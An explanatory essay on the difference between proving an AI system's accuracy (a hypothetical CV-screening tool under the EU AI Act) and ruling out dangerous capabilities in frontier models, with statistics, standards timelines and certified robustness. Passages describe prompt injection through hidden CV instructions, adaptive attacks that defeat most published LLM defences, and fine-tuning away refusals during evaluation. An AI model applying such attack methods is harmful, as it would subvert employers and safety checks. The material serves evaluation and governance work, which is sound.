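# Proving a property versus ruling out a capability in AI compliance

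## The two kinds of claim and where they come from

Laws and company policies on artificial intelligence require developers to support claims about their systems with evidence. Many of these are *property claims*, which are claims that a system performs at or above a given level on a defined measure and a defined population of cases. The European Union's AI Act calls for evidence of property claims by requiring certain systems to be accurate and robust. An *inability claim* is a claim that no realistic user or method could get a particular dangerous result from a model. Companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) make inability claims under their own safety policies, which require stronger precautions once a model can help with certain kinds of serious harm.

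Property claims and inability claims can both be supported by test scores and an argument about what the scores show. But a test that supports a property claim well may give very little support to an inability claim, mostly because of what each claim asserts.

### Two running examples

A company sells software that reads job applications and picks out those that meet an employer's requirements. The company (the *provider* under the AI Act) declares that the software classifies at least 90 per cent of applications correctly, meaning as experienced recruiters would. The company and the figure are invented, but the product is ordinary, and the Act counts AI used in hiring as high-risk. LatticeFlow's *EU AI Act Candidate Screening Mapping*, a vendor's catalogue of tests, describes tests that could be used to check such a tool. One measures how often the tool judges applicants correctly against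 individual job requirements, and in which direction it errs. Another rewords an applicant's data without changing its meaning and checks whether the prediction changes.

The other example is an imaginary developer's claim that its frontier model cannot significantly help a person with basic technical training to make a known biological weapon. The claim is modeled on a real threshold, CBRN-3, in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. A model reaches CBRN-3 if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps that level of training but covers only chemical and biological weapons. It treats novel weapons under a separate heading, which is why the claim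 in the example is limited to known ones.

### From ethics guidelines to the AI Act

The European list of desirable properties goes back to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). An expert group wrote the guidelines and revised them after more than 500 public comments. The group named seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. It included accuracy under technical robustness, along with reliability, reproducibility and a fall-back plan. In July 2020 the group turned the seven requirements into a checklist for developers to assess their own systems.

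In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework with a comparable list of the characteristics of trustworthy systems. NIST also recommended that organisations set "risk tolerances", but gave little guidance on how to define or use them (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*).

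The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) made a list of this kind binding on providers of high-risk systems. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and other articles cover areas such as data, record-keeping and human oversight. A provider demonstrates compliance through *conformity assessment*, a procedure in which the provider or an outside body establishes that a product meets legal requirements. The provider can make this easier by following a *harmonised standard*, a European technical standard. Once the EU has cited such a standard in its Official Journal, those who follow it are presumed to comply with the law.

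The Act does not set a minimum accuracy for CV-screening tools, and the standards may not either. In a 2024 brief, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre warned that standard-setters might be unable to fix an accuracy threshold for every type of system. It wanted them to specify how providers should choose and justify their measures and thresholds. The 90 per cent in the example is therefore the provider's own figure to defend. The provider has some time left to do so, because the EU has moved the start of the duties for hiring tools from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports.

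### From the first scaling policy to the frameworks of 2026

A CV-screening tool has one job, from which a tester can work out which cases matter, but a general-purpose model does not. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) started from this difference in *Frontier AI Regulation* when they proposed a different kind of rule. They argued that dangerous abilities can arise in general-purpose models unexpectedly and go unnoticed. They therefore defined frontier models as those that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. This definition includes models not yet known to have such abilities, so it puts their developers under scrutiny before anyone has found anything wrong.

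Anthropic (2023) put a similar idea into practice that September with the first Responsible Scaling Policy. The general framework came from Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR. Anthropic based the policy's form on laboratory biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. The policy centers on the *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. *Safeguards* are measures that reduce the harm from a capability the model has, such as classifiers that block harmful requests, limits on access, and security against theft. The 2025 version of the policy made the burden of proof explicit. Anthropic had to make a *required showing*, the evidence and argument a developer must produce before it may treat a model as below a threshold.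 If it failed, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI followed with its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Koessler and colleagues report that 16 companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set thresholds beyond which they would consider severe risks intolerable without adequate mitigation. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that built on such voluntary frameworks.

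The policies of 2026 rely less on fixed levels and more on argument. In February, Anthropic rewrote its policy around the requirement that a developer make a strong case for safety, because it could not specify in advance which tests would show whether a model had passed a threshold. It also began to publish reports that connect a model's capabilities to *threat models*, which are specific accounts of who could cause harm with a model, by what steps, and which step the model would make easier. The fullest form of such an argument is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The aviation and nuclear power industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, still describes them as something the company is building towards.

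The two traditions now overlap. Besides its high-risk list, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate those models and reduce the risks. It identifies such models partly by the amount of computation used to train them. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit both California's law and the European code of practice for these models. OpenAI lists both the NIST framework and METR's proposal among its influences. A compliance officer may well have to handle both kinds of claim in one document.

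### The logical form of each claim

The claim about the CV tool concerns an average. Let *e*(*x*) be 1 if the tool misclassifies application *x* and 0 if it does not. The provider then claims:

average of *e*(*x*) over the population of applications ≤ 0.10

One wrongly rejected applicant does not refute the claim that the tool is 90 per cent accurate, and neither do 100 among 1,000 applicants. But the claim is about a particular population of applications. Suppose that 80 per cent of the applications are for office jobs, where the tool is right 95 per cent of the time, and 20 per cent are for nursing jobs, where it is right 70 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90 per cent, so the claim is true, but a hospital that uses the tool only to hire nurses will find it right only 70 per cent of the time.

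The claim about the weapon concerns a maximum. Let *M* be the set of methods that a person might use with the model: ways of prompting it, tools to connect it to, repeated attempts, further training. Let *p*(*m*) be the chance that a person with basic training succeeds by method *m*, and *p*₀ the chance that the same person succeeds without the model. The difference is the *uplift*: how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the other tools they have. If δ is the smallest uplift that counts as significant, the developer claims:

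for every method *m* in *M*, *p*(*m*) − *p*₀ < δ

The inability claim is false if even one method in *M* reaches δ. Suppose that 9,999 of 10,000 methods fail and one works. Averaged over methods, the model fails 99.99 per cent of the time, and a CV tool that was right that often would be excellent. But the inability claim is still false, because someone who wants a weapon doesn't have to pick a method at random, and whoever finds the one that works can share it.

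Each symbol in that line requires a decision, and Anthropic made some of them openly in 2023. It based *p*₀ on the help available from sources such as search engines and textbooks, and excluded other companies' language models so that one dangerous product could not be used to justify another. It based *M* on the best techniques known at the time for drawing out a model's abilities, up to a cost of 1 per cent of what the model had cost to train. That budget is large enough to remove a model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests, so the claim is about what the model knows and can do without that habit, and a refusal is no evidence for it. δ is specified only by a word, "significantly" or "substantially", which two honest assessors could read differently.

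The same word affects what counts as a counterexample. To refute the claim, a method must actually give a person with basic training significant help, so one alarming answer is not enough. In 2023, for example, a model could supply weapons-related information missing from search engines, but too unreliably to be of practical use, and Anthropic placed it below the company's threshold.

Showing that a capability is present is easier than ruling it out. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that its model Astra had met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI ran extra evaluations before announcing this, but each success counted directly towards the conclusion. A failed attempt counts towards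 the opposite conclusion only if nobody else would have done better. The formula for the weapon claim requires an upper bound on what a model can do, and Anthropic conceded in its first policy that it was not then possible to set a true one for a generative model.

Developers soften the claim accordingly. In 2025 Anthropic committed to assessing whether a model was "unlikely" to reach a threshold, barring surprising advances in widely available ways of improving models after training. This is a reasonable promise, but its probability is of a different kind from the provider's 90 per cent, which is a frequency one can estimate by counting applications. "Unlikely" describes how confident the developer is that a statement about all methods is true, and counting cases cannot justify that confidence without further assumptions.

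### Why "presence versus absence" is only a first description

The same claim can be worded as the presence of something good or the absence of something bad. "At least 90 per cent right" and "at most 10 per cent wrong" are the same claim, but the second is about absence. Saying that the AI Act requires proof that something good is present, and that threshold policies require proof that something bad is absent, is therefore adequate only as a first description.

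Engineers also support much stronger claims of absence than that one. Koessler and colleagues note that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. That is close to "never", but it is still a rate over a defined population of flight-hours, and gusts of wind are not chosen to exploit an aircraft's weaknesses.

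A person who wants a weapon studies the model, so it matters a great deal who chooses the inputs. Most job applicants give no thought to a classifier's weak points, but some may, and an applicant who hides text in a CV to fool the software is acting partly like the person who wants a weapon. The cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 applies to such attacks, and the JRC observes that attacks specific to AI and the defences against them keep changing. A provider who declares that *no* applicant can trick the tool has made an inability claim, whichever law the declaration falls under. Policies about dangerous abilities can also contain ordinary measurements. Anthropic defined its 2023 threshold for self-replicating models partly as a success rate of 50 per cent on a list of tasks.

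A policy can also depend on how likely harm is, not only on whether it is possible. Koessler and colleagues found that companies set thresholds mostly by whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and much less by how likely that harm is. They consider this a weakness because a threshold can then be stricter than the danger warrants, for example if malicious people lack access to the model or society has strengthened its defences. Their alternative is a *risk threshold*, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, which would make the question one about rates again. But they also judge present estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base such decisions on, and recommend that companies keep relying mainly on capability thresholds, using risk thresholds as a guide to where to set them. That seems right for now, though a rate would be more useful to know if somebody could estimate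 it.

Ruling out a capability is hard, but people attempt it because a single failure could do enormous harm. A wrongly rejected job applicant suffers a real injury, but a recruiter can review the decision and the provider can correct the software. The catastrophes that Anthropic had in mind in 2023 involve thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Koessler and colleagues imagine a company that accepts a 0.01 per cent increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon. If that means one extra chance in 10,000, and the weapon would kill 100,000 people, releasing the model adds ten expected deaths. An error rate of 10 per cent may be tolerable in recruitment, but a probability a thousand times smaller is still serious when the failure involves such a weapon.

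### Terms for testing a model

The developer in the second example cannot ask volunteers to make a pathogen and see how far they get, so it uses *proxy tasks*, which are safe tasks that stand in for one too dangerous to test directly. A proxy task might be a laboratory procedure on a harmless microbe that requires similar skills.

How well the model does on these tasks depends on the people running them. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test, by prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Testers can easily do too little of it. In October 2024, reviewing the first year of its policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers or taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. The *elicitation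 gap* is the difference between what testers got from a model and what someone else could get from it.

A *clean result* is a set of trials in which the dangerous outcome never occurred. If the model shows some ability on the proxy tasks but falls short of the threshold, the developer also needs a *safety margin*, which is a gap between the test result and the threshold that allows for errors in the test and later improvements in what people can do with the model.

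## Showing that a system is accurate and robust

To sell the CV-screening tool as at least 90 per cent accurate, its provider has to test it, declare the result to buyers, document the evidence, assess that evidence against the AI Act and monitor the tool once employers are using it. Most of the difficulty is in the testing, because any error in the test carries over into the other steps.

### Setting the pass mark in advance

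Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test a high-risk system before sale, against predefined metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A metric is a rule for turning test results into a number. The Act does not define "probabilistic threshold", but the term most naturally means a pass mark that permits some rate of error and allows for luck in the choice of test cases.

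Accuracy alone can be a poor metric. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 applicants meet an employer's requirements. A program that rejects everybody is 90 per cent accurate, because it is right about the other 900. A tool that is 95 per cent accurate could still reject 40 of the 100 qualified applicants, if it also accepted 10 unqualified ones. A provider that relies on an accuracy figure should therefore also set a minimum for the share of qualified applicants that the tool finds.

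European standards are unlikely to supply the numbers. CEN and CENELEC, which are drafting most of the standards for the Act, sent a draft on risk management, prEN 18228, to their national members for comment in May 2026. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), would make providers set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". It requires them to consider the probability and severity of harm, and it counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, so a provider could not dismiss wrongful rejections by arguing that they injure nobody.

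The pass mark should allow for luck. If the tool's true accuracy is exactly 90 per cent, it will get an average of 900 answers right in a random sample of 1,000 applications, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 9.5. A score of 919 is about two standard deviations above that average, and such a tool will reach it about one time in 40. So 919 is a sensible pass mark for a claim of "at least 90 per cent".

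That protection disappears if the provider can keep trying. Suppose it tests 20 versions of the tool, each truly 90 per cent accurate, and sells the best scorer. If the versions' results are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 919 is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 per cent. Something similar happens in public rankings of language models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, before it released Llama 4. A provider can avoid the problem by choosing a version on one set of applications and testing only that version on another.

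### What 950 correct answers show

Suppose that the chosen version gets 950 of 1,000 fresh applications right. The observed accuracy is 95 per cent, but a different 1,000 would have given a slightly different figure. A *Wilson interval* gives the range of true accuracies that fit the result. It contains every value *p* for which

|0.95 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 1,000)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's score and the true accuracy *p*. The formula uses 1.96 because about 95 per cent of random samples score within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. If *p* is 0.935, for example, the standard error is 0.0078, and 1.96 times that is 0.015, which just covers the gap between 0.935 and 0.95. Solving for both ends gives an interval of about 93.5 to 96.2 per cent.

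The whole interval is above 90 per cent, so the test comfortably supports the claim. If the tool had got 95 of only 100 applications right, the score would be the same, but the interval would run from 88.8 to 97.8 per cent and the provider could not rule out a true accuracy below 90 per cent.

Article 15 requires the provider to state the level of accuracy, and the metric behind it, in the tool's instructions. The true accuracy is about as likely to be below the observed 95 per cent as above it, so it is safer to state the lower end of the interval or the 90 per cent that the provider set out to show. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe foreseeable circumstances that could change the accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the tool performs for particular groups of people.

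### Errors that the interval leaves out

The calculation accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the provider drew the 1,000 applications at random from the same population the tool will assess, and that the answers used to score the tool are correct.

The easiest gap to see is in the results for small groups. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 applicants trained abroad, and that the tool judges 34 of them correctly, or 85 per cent. It then judges 916 of the other 960 correctly, so the lower accuracy for the 40 barely changes the overall score. But the Wilson interval for the 40 runs from 71 to 93 per cent. The tool may be as accurate for these applicants as the provider declares, or it may misjudge more than one in four of them. To narrow the uncertainty to about three points either way, the provider would need about 540 foreign-trained applicants. Because they make up 4 per cent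 of the total, a random sample would need about 13,500 applications to include that many. The provider would do better to seek out their applications deliberately, and then weight the results by their share of all applicants when calculating the overall figure.

Looking at many groups creates the opposite problem, because a group can look worse by chance. Even if the tool is equally accurate for 20 groups, the provider should expect about one of the 20 intervals to miss the true value. A bad result for one group is a reason to collect more cases from that group before drawing a conclusion.

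Some groups are also hard to identify because the law restricts the use of data such as ethnic origin and health. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law of July 2026 often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets providers use such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must keep the data secure and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Providers therefore have less excuse for not checking their tools for ethnic bias.

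The answer key may be wrong too. "Correct" in the CV example means that the tool agrees with experienced recruiters, whereas an employer wants to know who could do the job. Suppose that recruiters judge suitability correctly for 80 per cent of applicants, and the tool agrees with them on 95 per cent. The tool could then be right about suitability for as few as 75 per cent of applicants, if it disagrees with the recruiters only where they were right, or as many as 85 per cent, if it disagrees only where they were wrong. Either way, the declared 95 per cent overstates how often the tool is right about suitability. If the recruiters undervalue applicants who have taken career breaks, a tool that does the same will still score well on the test.

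Better labels are hard to get because an employer can see how the people it hires perform, but not how the people it rejected would have performed. The honest course is to declare that the test measured "agreement with experienced recruiters" and to check separately whether those recruiters' judgments predict job performance.

Leaked test data also inflates the score. People often send nearly the same CV to many employers, so the same person can easily appear in both the training data and the test data. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 test applications have near-copies in the training data and the tool gets all 400 right. It gets 550 of the other 600 right, or 91.7 per cent, with an interval of 89.2 to 93.6, so it no longer passes. Splitting the data by person, so that nobody appears in both sets, removes most of this error, although it does not catch different people who copied the same template.

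A tool's accuracy can also fall because applicants change. Suppose that the tool is right about 95 per cent of CVs that people wrote themselves but only 80 per cent of those that a chatbot rewrote. If the share of rewritten CVs is *s*, overall accuracy is 95 − 15*s* per cent, which drops below 90 once more than a third of applicants use a chatbot. A provider that tested the tool properly before this became common could now be selling a tool that is less accurate than its instructions state. Testing more CVs from that earlier period would only give a more precise estimate of the tool's accuracy at that time.

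### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

Many developers test on a *benchmark*, a ready-made set of tasks with a scoring method, and assume it measures what its name says. A tool might score well on a benchmark called "fairness" or "reasoning" without being especially good at either. A test has *construct validity*, a term from psychology, if it measures what it is supposed to measure.

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns, Romanou and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to check how 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences defined their subjects, chose their tasks and analysed their scores. Many of the benchmarks set out to measure broad and contested qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without clearly defining them. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests when comparing models. For the other 84 per cent, readers often can't tell whether a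 two-point lead is a real difference or the kind of chance variation that a Wilson interval would show.

The review looked at how people built the benchmarks, so it doesn't show how far off any particular score is. Checking individual questions gives a better idea. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2025), Gema, Leang, Hong and colleagues checked by hand a sample of questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic and professional knowledge. They estimated that about 6.5 per cent of MMLU's questions contained errors, such as a wrong answer key or an unclear question. Among the virology questions they examined, the figure was 57 per cent. A few per cent of bad questions may not distort the average over the whole test much, but the virology score by itself would be a very poor measure of a model's knowledge of viruses.

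Benchmarks can also become unreliable. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks that had been a standard measure of coding ability. It had audited 138 tasks that a strong model often failed, and found that in more than half of them the tests rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Because the faulty tests lowered scores while memorization raised them, no simple adjustment could correct the total.

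The CV tool's own test still has value. The provider knows what the tool is for and can write tasks to match, which is much easier than defining "reasoning". But a provider that buys a test should ask what the test's questions have in common with the applications employers will receive. Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage better benchmarks and measurement methods, which suggests the drafters did not think the existing ones were good enough.

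### The file, the standards and the assessor

The provider puts its evidence into the *technical documentation*, a file that describes the tool, its data, the tests, the metrics and the results, and includes dated, signed test reports. The file must demonstrate that the system complies, so a bare list of scores is not enough. Since the amendments, European Parliament and Council rules let small and medium-sized firms, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", use a simplified form. This reduces paperwork, but a small provider still needs 1,000 well-chosen applications to support the same claim.

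Harmonised standards are supposed to make this easier. Under Article 40, a system that follows one is presumed to conform to the law, but only for the requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission explains that public authorities must then prove that the system does not comply. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas and listed accuracy and robustness separately. Each standard cited in the EU's Official Journal has an annex that matches its clauses to the legal requirements, so a provider can see exactly what the presumption covers.

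At present it covers very little. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed their first deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026 the EU had cited one standard for high-risk systems and the rest were still in development. (For general-purpose models the Commission had not even requested standards. Developers of those can follow a code of practice, but it carries no presumption.)

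The one standard is EN 18286, on quality management. A quality management system is the set of procedures, responsibilities and records a company uses to control its work, and Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have one. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect as a harmonised standard to 14 October. EVS's *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026), an article from the Estonian standards body, describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. A provider that follows the standard is presumed to run its work properly. Following it makes a sloppy test less likely, but a well-run company can still make an inaccurate product, so compliance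 is not evidence that the tool is 90 per cent accurate.

The other standards that matter for the CV tool are at earlier stages.

| Subject | Document | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | in effect as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | draft sent out for comment, May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | draft sent out for comment, May 2026 |
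| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | draft sent out for comment, May 2026 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | in development; German project began August 2026 |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | in development; German project began August 2026 |

The project pages of the German standards institute, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* for accuracy and its counterpart for robustness, both give 4 August 2026 as the start date. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, from a project that supports European standards experts, says that the accuracy part will contain terminology, requirements and guidance and is not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to set a figure for recruitment software.

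The standard may also arrive late. iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*, a catalogue entry for the logging part, gives an expected publication date of 30 May 2027, a year after the draft went out for comment. If the accuracy part went out no earlier than August 2026 and takes as long, it will appear in August 2027 at the earliest. EN 18286 then took another three months to gain legal effect, and a similar wait would take the accuracy standard to roughly November 2027, weeks before the duties for hiring tools begin on 2 December. A provider would be unwise to delay its testing until the standard appears.

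The standards bodies have tried to speed up. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explained that if national members responded positively to a draft, the bodies would skip the usual formal vote and deal with any comments in the next version. This saves months, but a first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. Outsiders also find the process hard to follow. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, asked the Commission to make it more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

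Late standards were also a reason for postponing the law. The December 2027 date applies to hiring and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, the European Parliament and Council moved the start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A tool that reaches the market before the date that applies to it does not have to meet the new duties unless its design changes significantly. A CV tool from 2026 could therefore remain on sale for years without any of the evidence described here. However, a provider that regularly retrains its model will find it hard to argue that the design has not changed significantly.

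Once the file is complete, it must be assessed, and Article 43 lets most Annex III providers do this themselves. The provider checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its own documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, can require a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to assess systems. So unless an authority later asks for the file, the company that sells the CV tool may be the only one to have judged the tool's evidence.

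### Monitoring after the sale

The Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life. The 2026 amendments dropped a planned compulsory monitoring template and instead require the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027. The draft logging standard at iTeh Standards would require systems to record events automatically, partly so that providers can monitor the systems after sale. It suggests logging changes in the accuracy of a system's predictions, among other changes.

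Software can log its decisions but not whether they were right. To check this, the CV provider could draw 300 applications at random every quarter, both accepted and rejected, and have recruiters judge them without seeing the tool's decisions. By the same calculation as before, 259 or fewer correct decisions by the tool would be strong evidence that its accuracy had fallen below 90 per cent.

But a check of this size misses small declines. If accuracy had slipped to 89 per cent, the tool would score 259 or fewer less than one time in ten. At 85 per cent, it would do so about three times in four. To detect slow changes, the provider can pool several quarters, or it can investigate at a higher score, say 265, and accept some false alarms. Investigating sooner seems the better choice here, because taking up some recruiters' time with a false alarm is less harmful than depriving people of jobs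 by missing a decline.

The result of 950 out of 1,000 applies only to the version that was tested. If the provider changes the system after sale in a way not planned for in the original assessment, and the change affects compliance or the system's purpose, Article 43 requires a new assessment.

### Robustness, and people who try to fool the tool

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the three do not all require the same evidence. Robustness in the Act means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, such as a badly scanned CV or a date in an unfamiliar format. Because nobody chooses these to defeat the tool, the provider can collect a realistic sample of them and report how often the tool handles them correctly, which is another property claim.

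Cybersecurity concerns people who try to change what a system does. The Act lists several ways they might do it, including corrupting the training data and feeding the system *adversarial examples*, which are inputs designed to cause a mistake. The evidence needed to show cybersecurity is very different from the evidence needed to show robustness. A provider might fairly call the tool robust if a random rewording of a CV changes its decision 1 per cent of the time. But an applicant who can try 200 rewordings on a copy of the tool has about an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of finding one that works, if the attempts are independent. An applicant who learns from each attempt will need fewer.

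Providers usually test robustness by attacking their own systems. A successful attack reveals a weakness they can fix, but if every attack fails, they still know little about what a more inventive attacker would do. Researchers who publish defences have the same difficulty. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues re-examined 12 recent defences for language models. Some were meant to stop users from getting a model to break its rules, and others to stop *prompt injection*, in which text that a model reads, such as a web page or a CV, contains instructions for it to follow. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search and human testers, and got past most of the 12 more than 90 per cent of the time.

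The original tests had mostly relied on fixed attacks that were not adapted to the new defence. The equivalent for a CV tool built on a language model would be to try a few well-known hidden sentences, such as an instruction to recommend the applicant, and declare the tool secure once it ignores them. A better test gives skilled attackers full knowledge of the defence and a stated amount of time. The provider can then report how much effort the attackers made, so that buyers can judge it, but it still cannot prove that they would have found nothing with another week.

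Under Article 15, the law requires measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, not such a proof. Under the amended Article 42, a high-risk system can also satisfy the Act's cybersecurity requirement by meeting the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. A draft standard on AI security, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is out for comment. Complying with the law does not show whether anyone can fool the tool.

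A new ban in the amended Act comes closer to requiring an inability claim, and it shows how legislators make one manageable. From 2 December 2026, a provider may not sell a system that produces realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, if that result is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The ban on selling does not cover results that take "significant technical modification" to obtain. This leaves out many of the hardest cases that a claim about every realistic method would have to cover, so ordinary testing can establish much more of what a provider needs to show.

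### Proving that an output will not change

A provider can prove that a system resists some attacks, which is stronger evidence than trying those attacks and failing. *Certified robustness* is a mathematical guarantee that a system's output stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given one. Genorma's catalogue entry *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* describes a standard on how to choose and use formal methods to prove such properties of neural networks.

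One certified method, randomised ablation, suits the CV tool because it deals with changes to individual words. Levine and Feizi introduced it for images in 2020, and other researchers later adapted it to text. The tool judges many copies of a document, each with most of its words blanked out, and takes a vote, so an attacker who changes only a few words cannot affect most of the copies. For a 400-word CV, it could work as follows.

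1. The tool makes 10,000 copies of the CV. In each copy it keeps 20 words, chosen at random, and blanks out the other 380.
2. A classifier judges every copy, and the majority verdict becomes the tool's decision. Suppose that 9,600 copies come out as "meets the requirements". Allowing for luck in the choice of words, the provider can be 99.9 per cent confident that the share among *all* possible copies is above 95 per cent.
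3. Now suppose that an attacker replaces any 11 words. A copy that happens to keep none of those 11 is identical to one from the original CV, so the classifier gives the same verdict. The chance that a random copy keeps at least one of them is 1 − (380/400 × 379/399 × … × 370/390), or about 43.5 per cent.
4. In the worst case, every copy that keeps a changed word switches to "does not meet the requirements". The original verdict still has at least 95 − 43.5 = 51.5 per cent of the vote, so the decision stands.

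With 12 changed words the worst case falls below half, so the certificate covers at most 11 changes. It holds for every choice of 11 words and every possible replacement. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, that is more than 10⁶⁹ altered CVs, too many to test one at a time. The guarantee has the same "for every" form as an inability claim, and the provider can support it because the set of allowed changes is exactly defined. The only remaining uncertainty is the 0.1 per cent chance of an unlucky sample.

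The method makes the classifier less accurate, though. It has to decide from 20 words out of 400, so many qualified people will look unqualified. If it sees 100 words, it will judge better, but the certificate cannot cover more than two changed words, even when all the copies agree. Judging 10,000 copies of each CV also takes a lot of computation, particularly with a large language model. Zeng, Xu, Zheng and colleagues tested a version of the method in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks*, published in 2023. They could certify just over half of a set of short news items against changes to any five words, and just over half of a set of film-review sentences against changes to any two.

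Work on images has gone further but has a similar limit. In 2022 Carlini, Tramèr, Dvijotham and colleagues used a related method that adds random noise to an image and then removes it. They certified correct answers for 71 per cent of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The certificate covered changes up to a distance of 0.5, where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. If an attacker spread a change of that size evenly over an image, each value would move by less than one step between the 256 brightness levels that a screen can show.

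Attackers can also make changes beyond the certified distance. The CV certificate covers only replaced words, so it does not apply if an applicant adds a hidden paragraph. The certificate guarantees that a decision is stable, which is not always what an employer wants. If the tool wrongly rejects a qualified nurse and has an 11-word certificate for her CV, it would still reject her after any 11 word replacements. Replacing the single word "licensed" with "unlicensed" ought to change the decision, but a tool with an 11-word certificate for that CV is certain to make the same decision.

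## Stating what must be ruled out and who must show it

Nobody can define every way of using a language model to make a weapon as precisely as a provider can define word replacements in a CV. A developer therefore has to narrow its concern to a claim that tests can support or undermine, and decide in advance what it will do if the results are inconclusive.

### Turning a fear into a testable claim

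The claim "This model might help terrorists make a biological weapon" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify how destructive the weapon is, who is making it, how much money and time they have, or what they could do without the model. Developers specify these details differently. The table compares three thresholds: CBRN-3 from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Tier 2 from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the novel-weapons threshold from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

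| Detail | CBRN-3 | Tier 2 | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | people with a basic science or engineering background | novices with a basic relevant technical background | a team that includes recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| Resources | funding and up to a year | not specified | millions of dollars |
| Weapon | chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | known biological or chemical | new chemical or biological, with effects at least comparable to COVID-19 |
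| Help available without the model | online resources of 2023 | tools of 2021 | the best AI models of 2023 |

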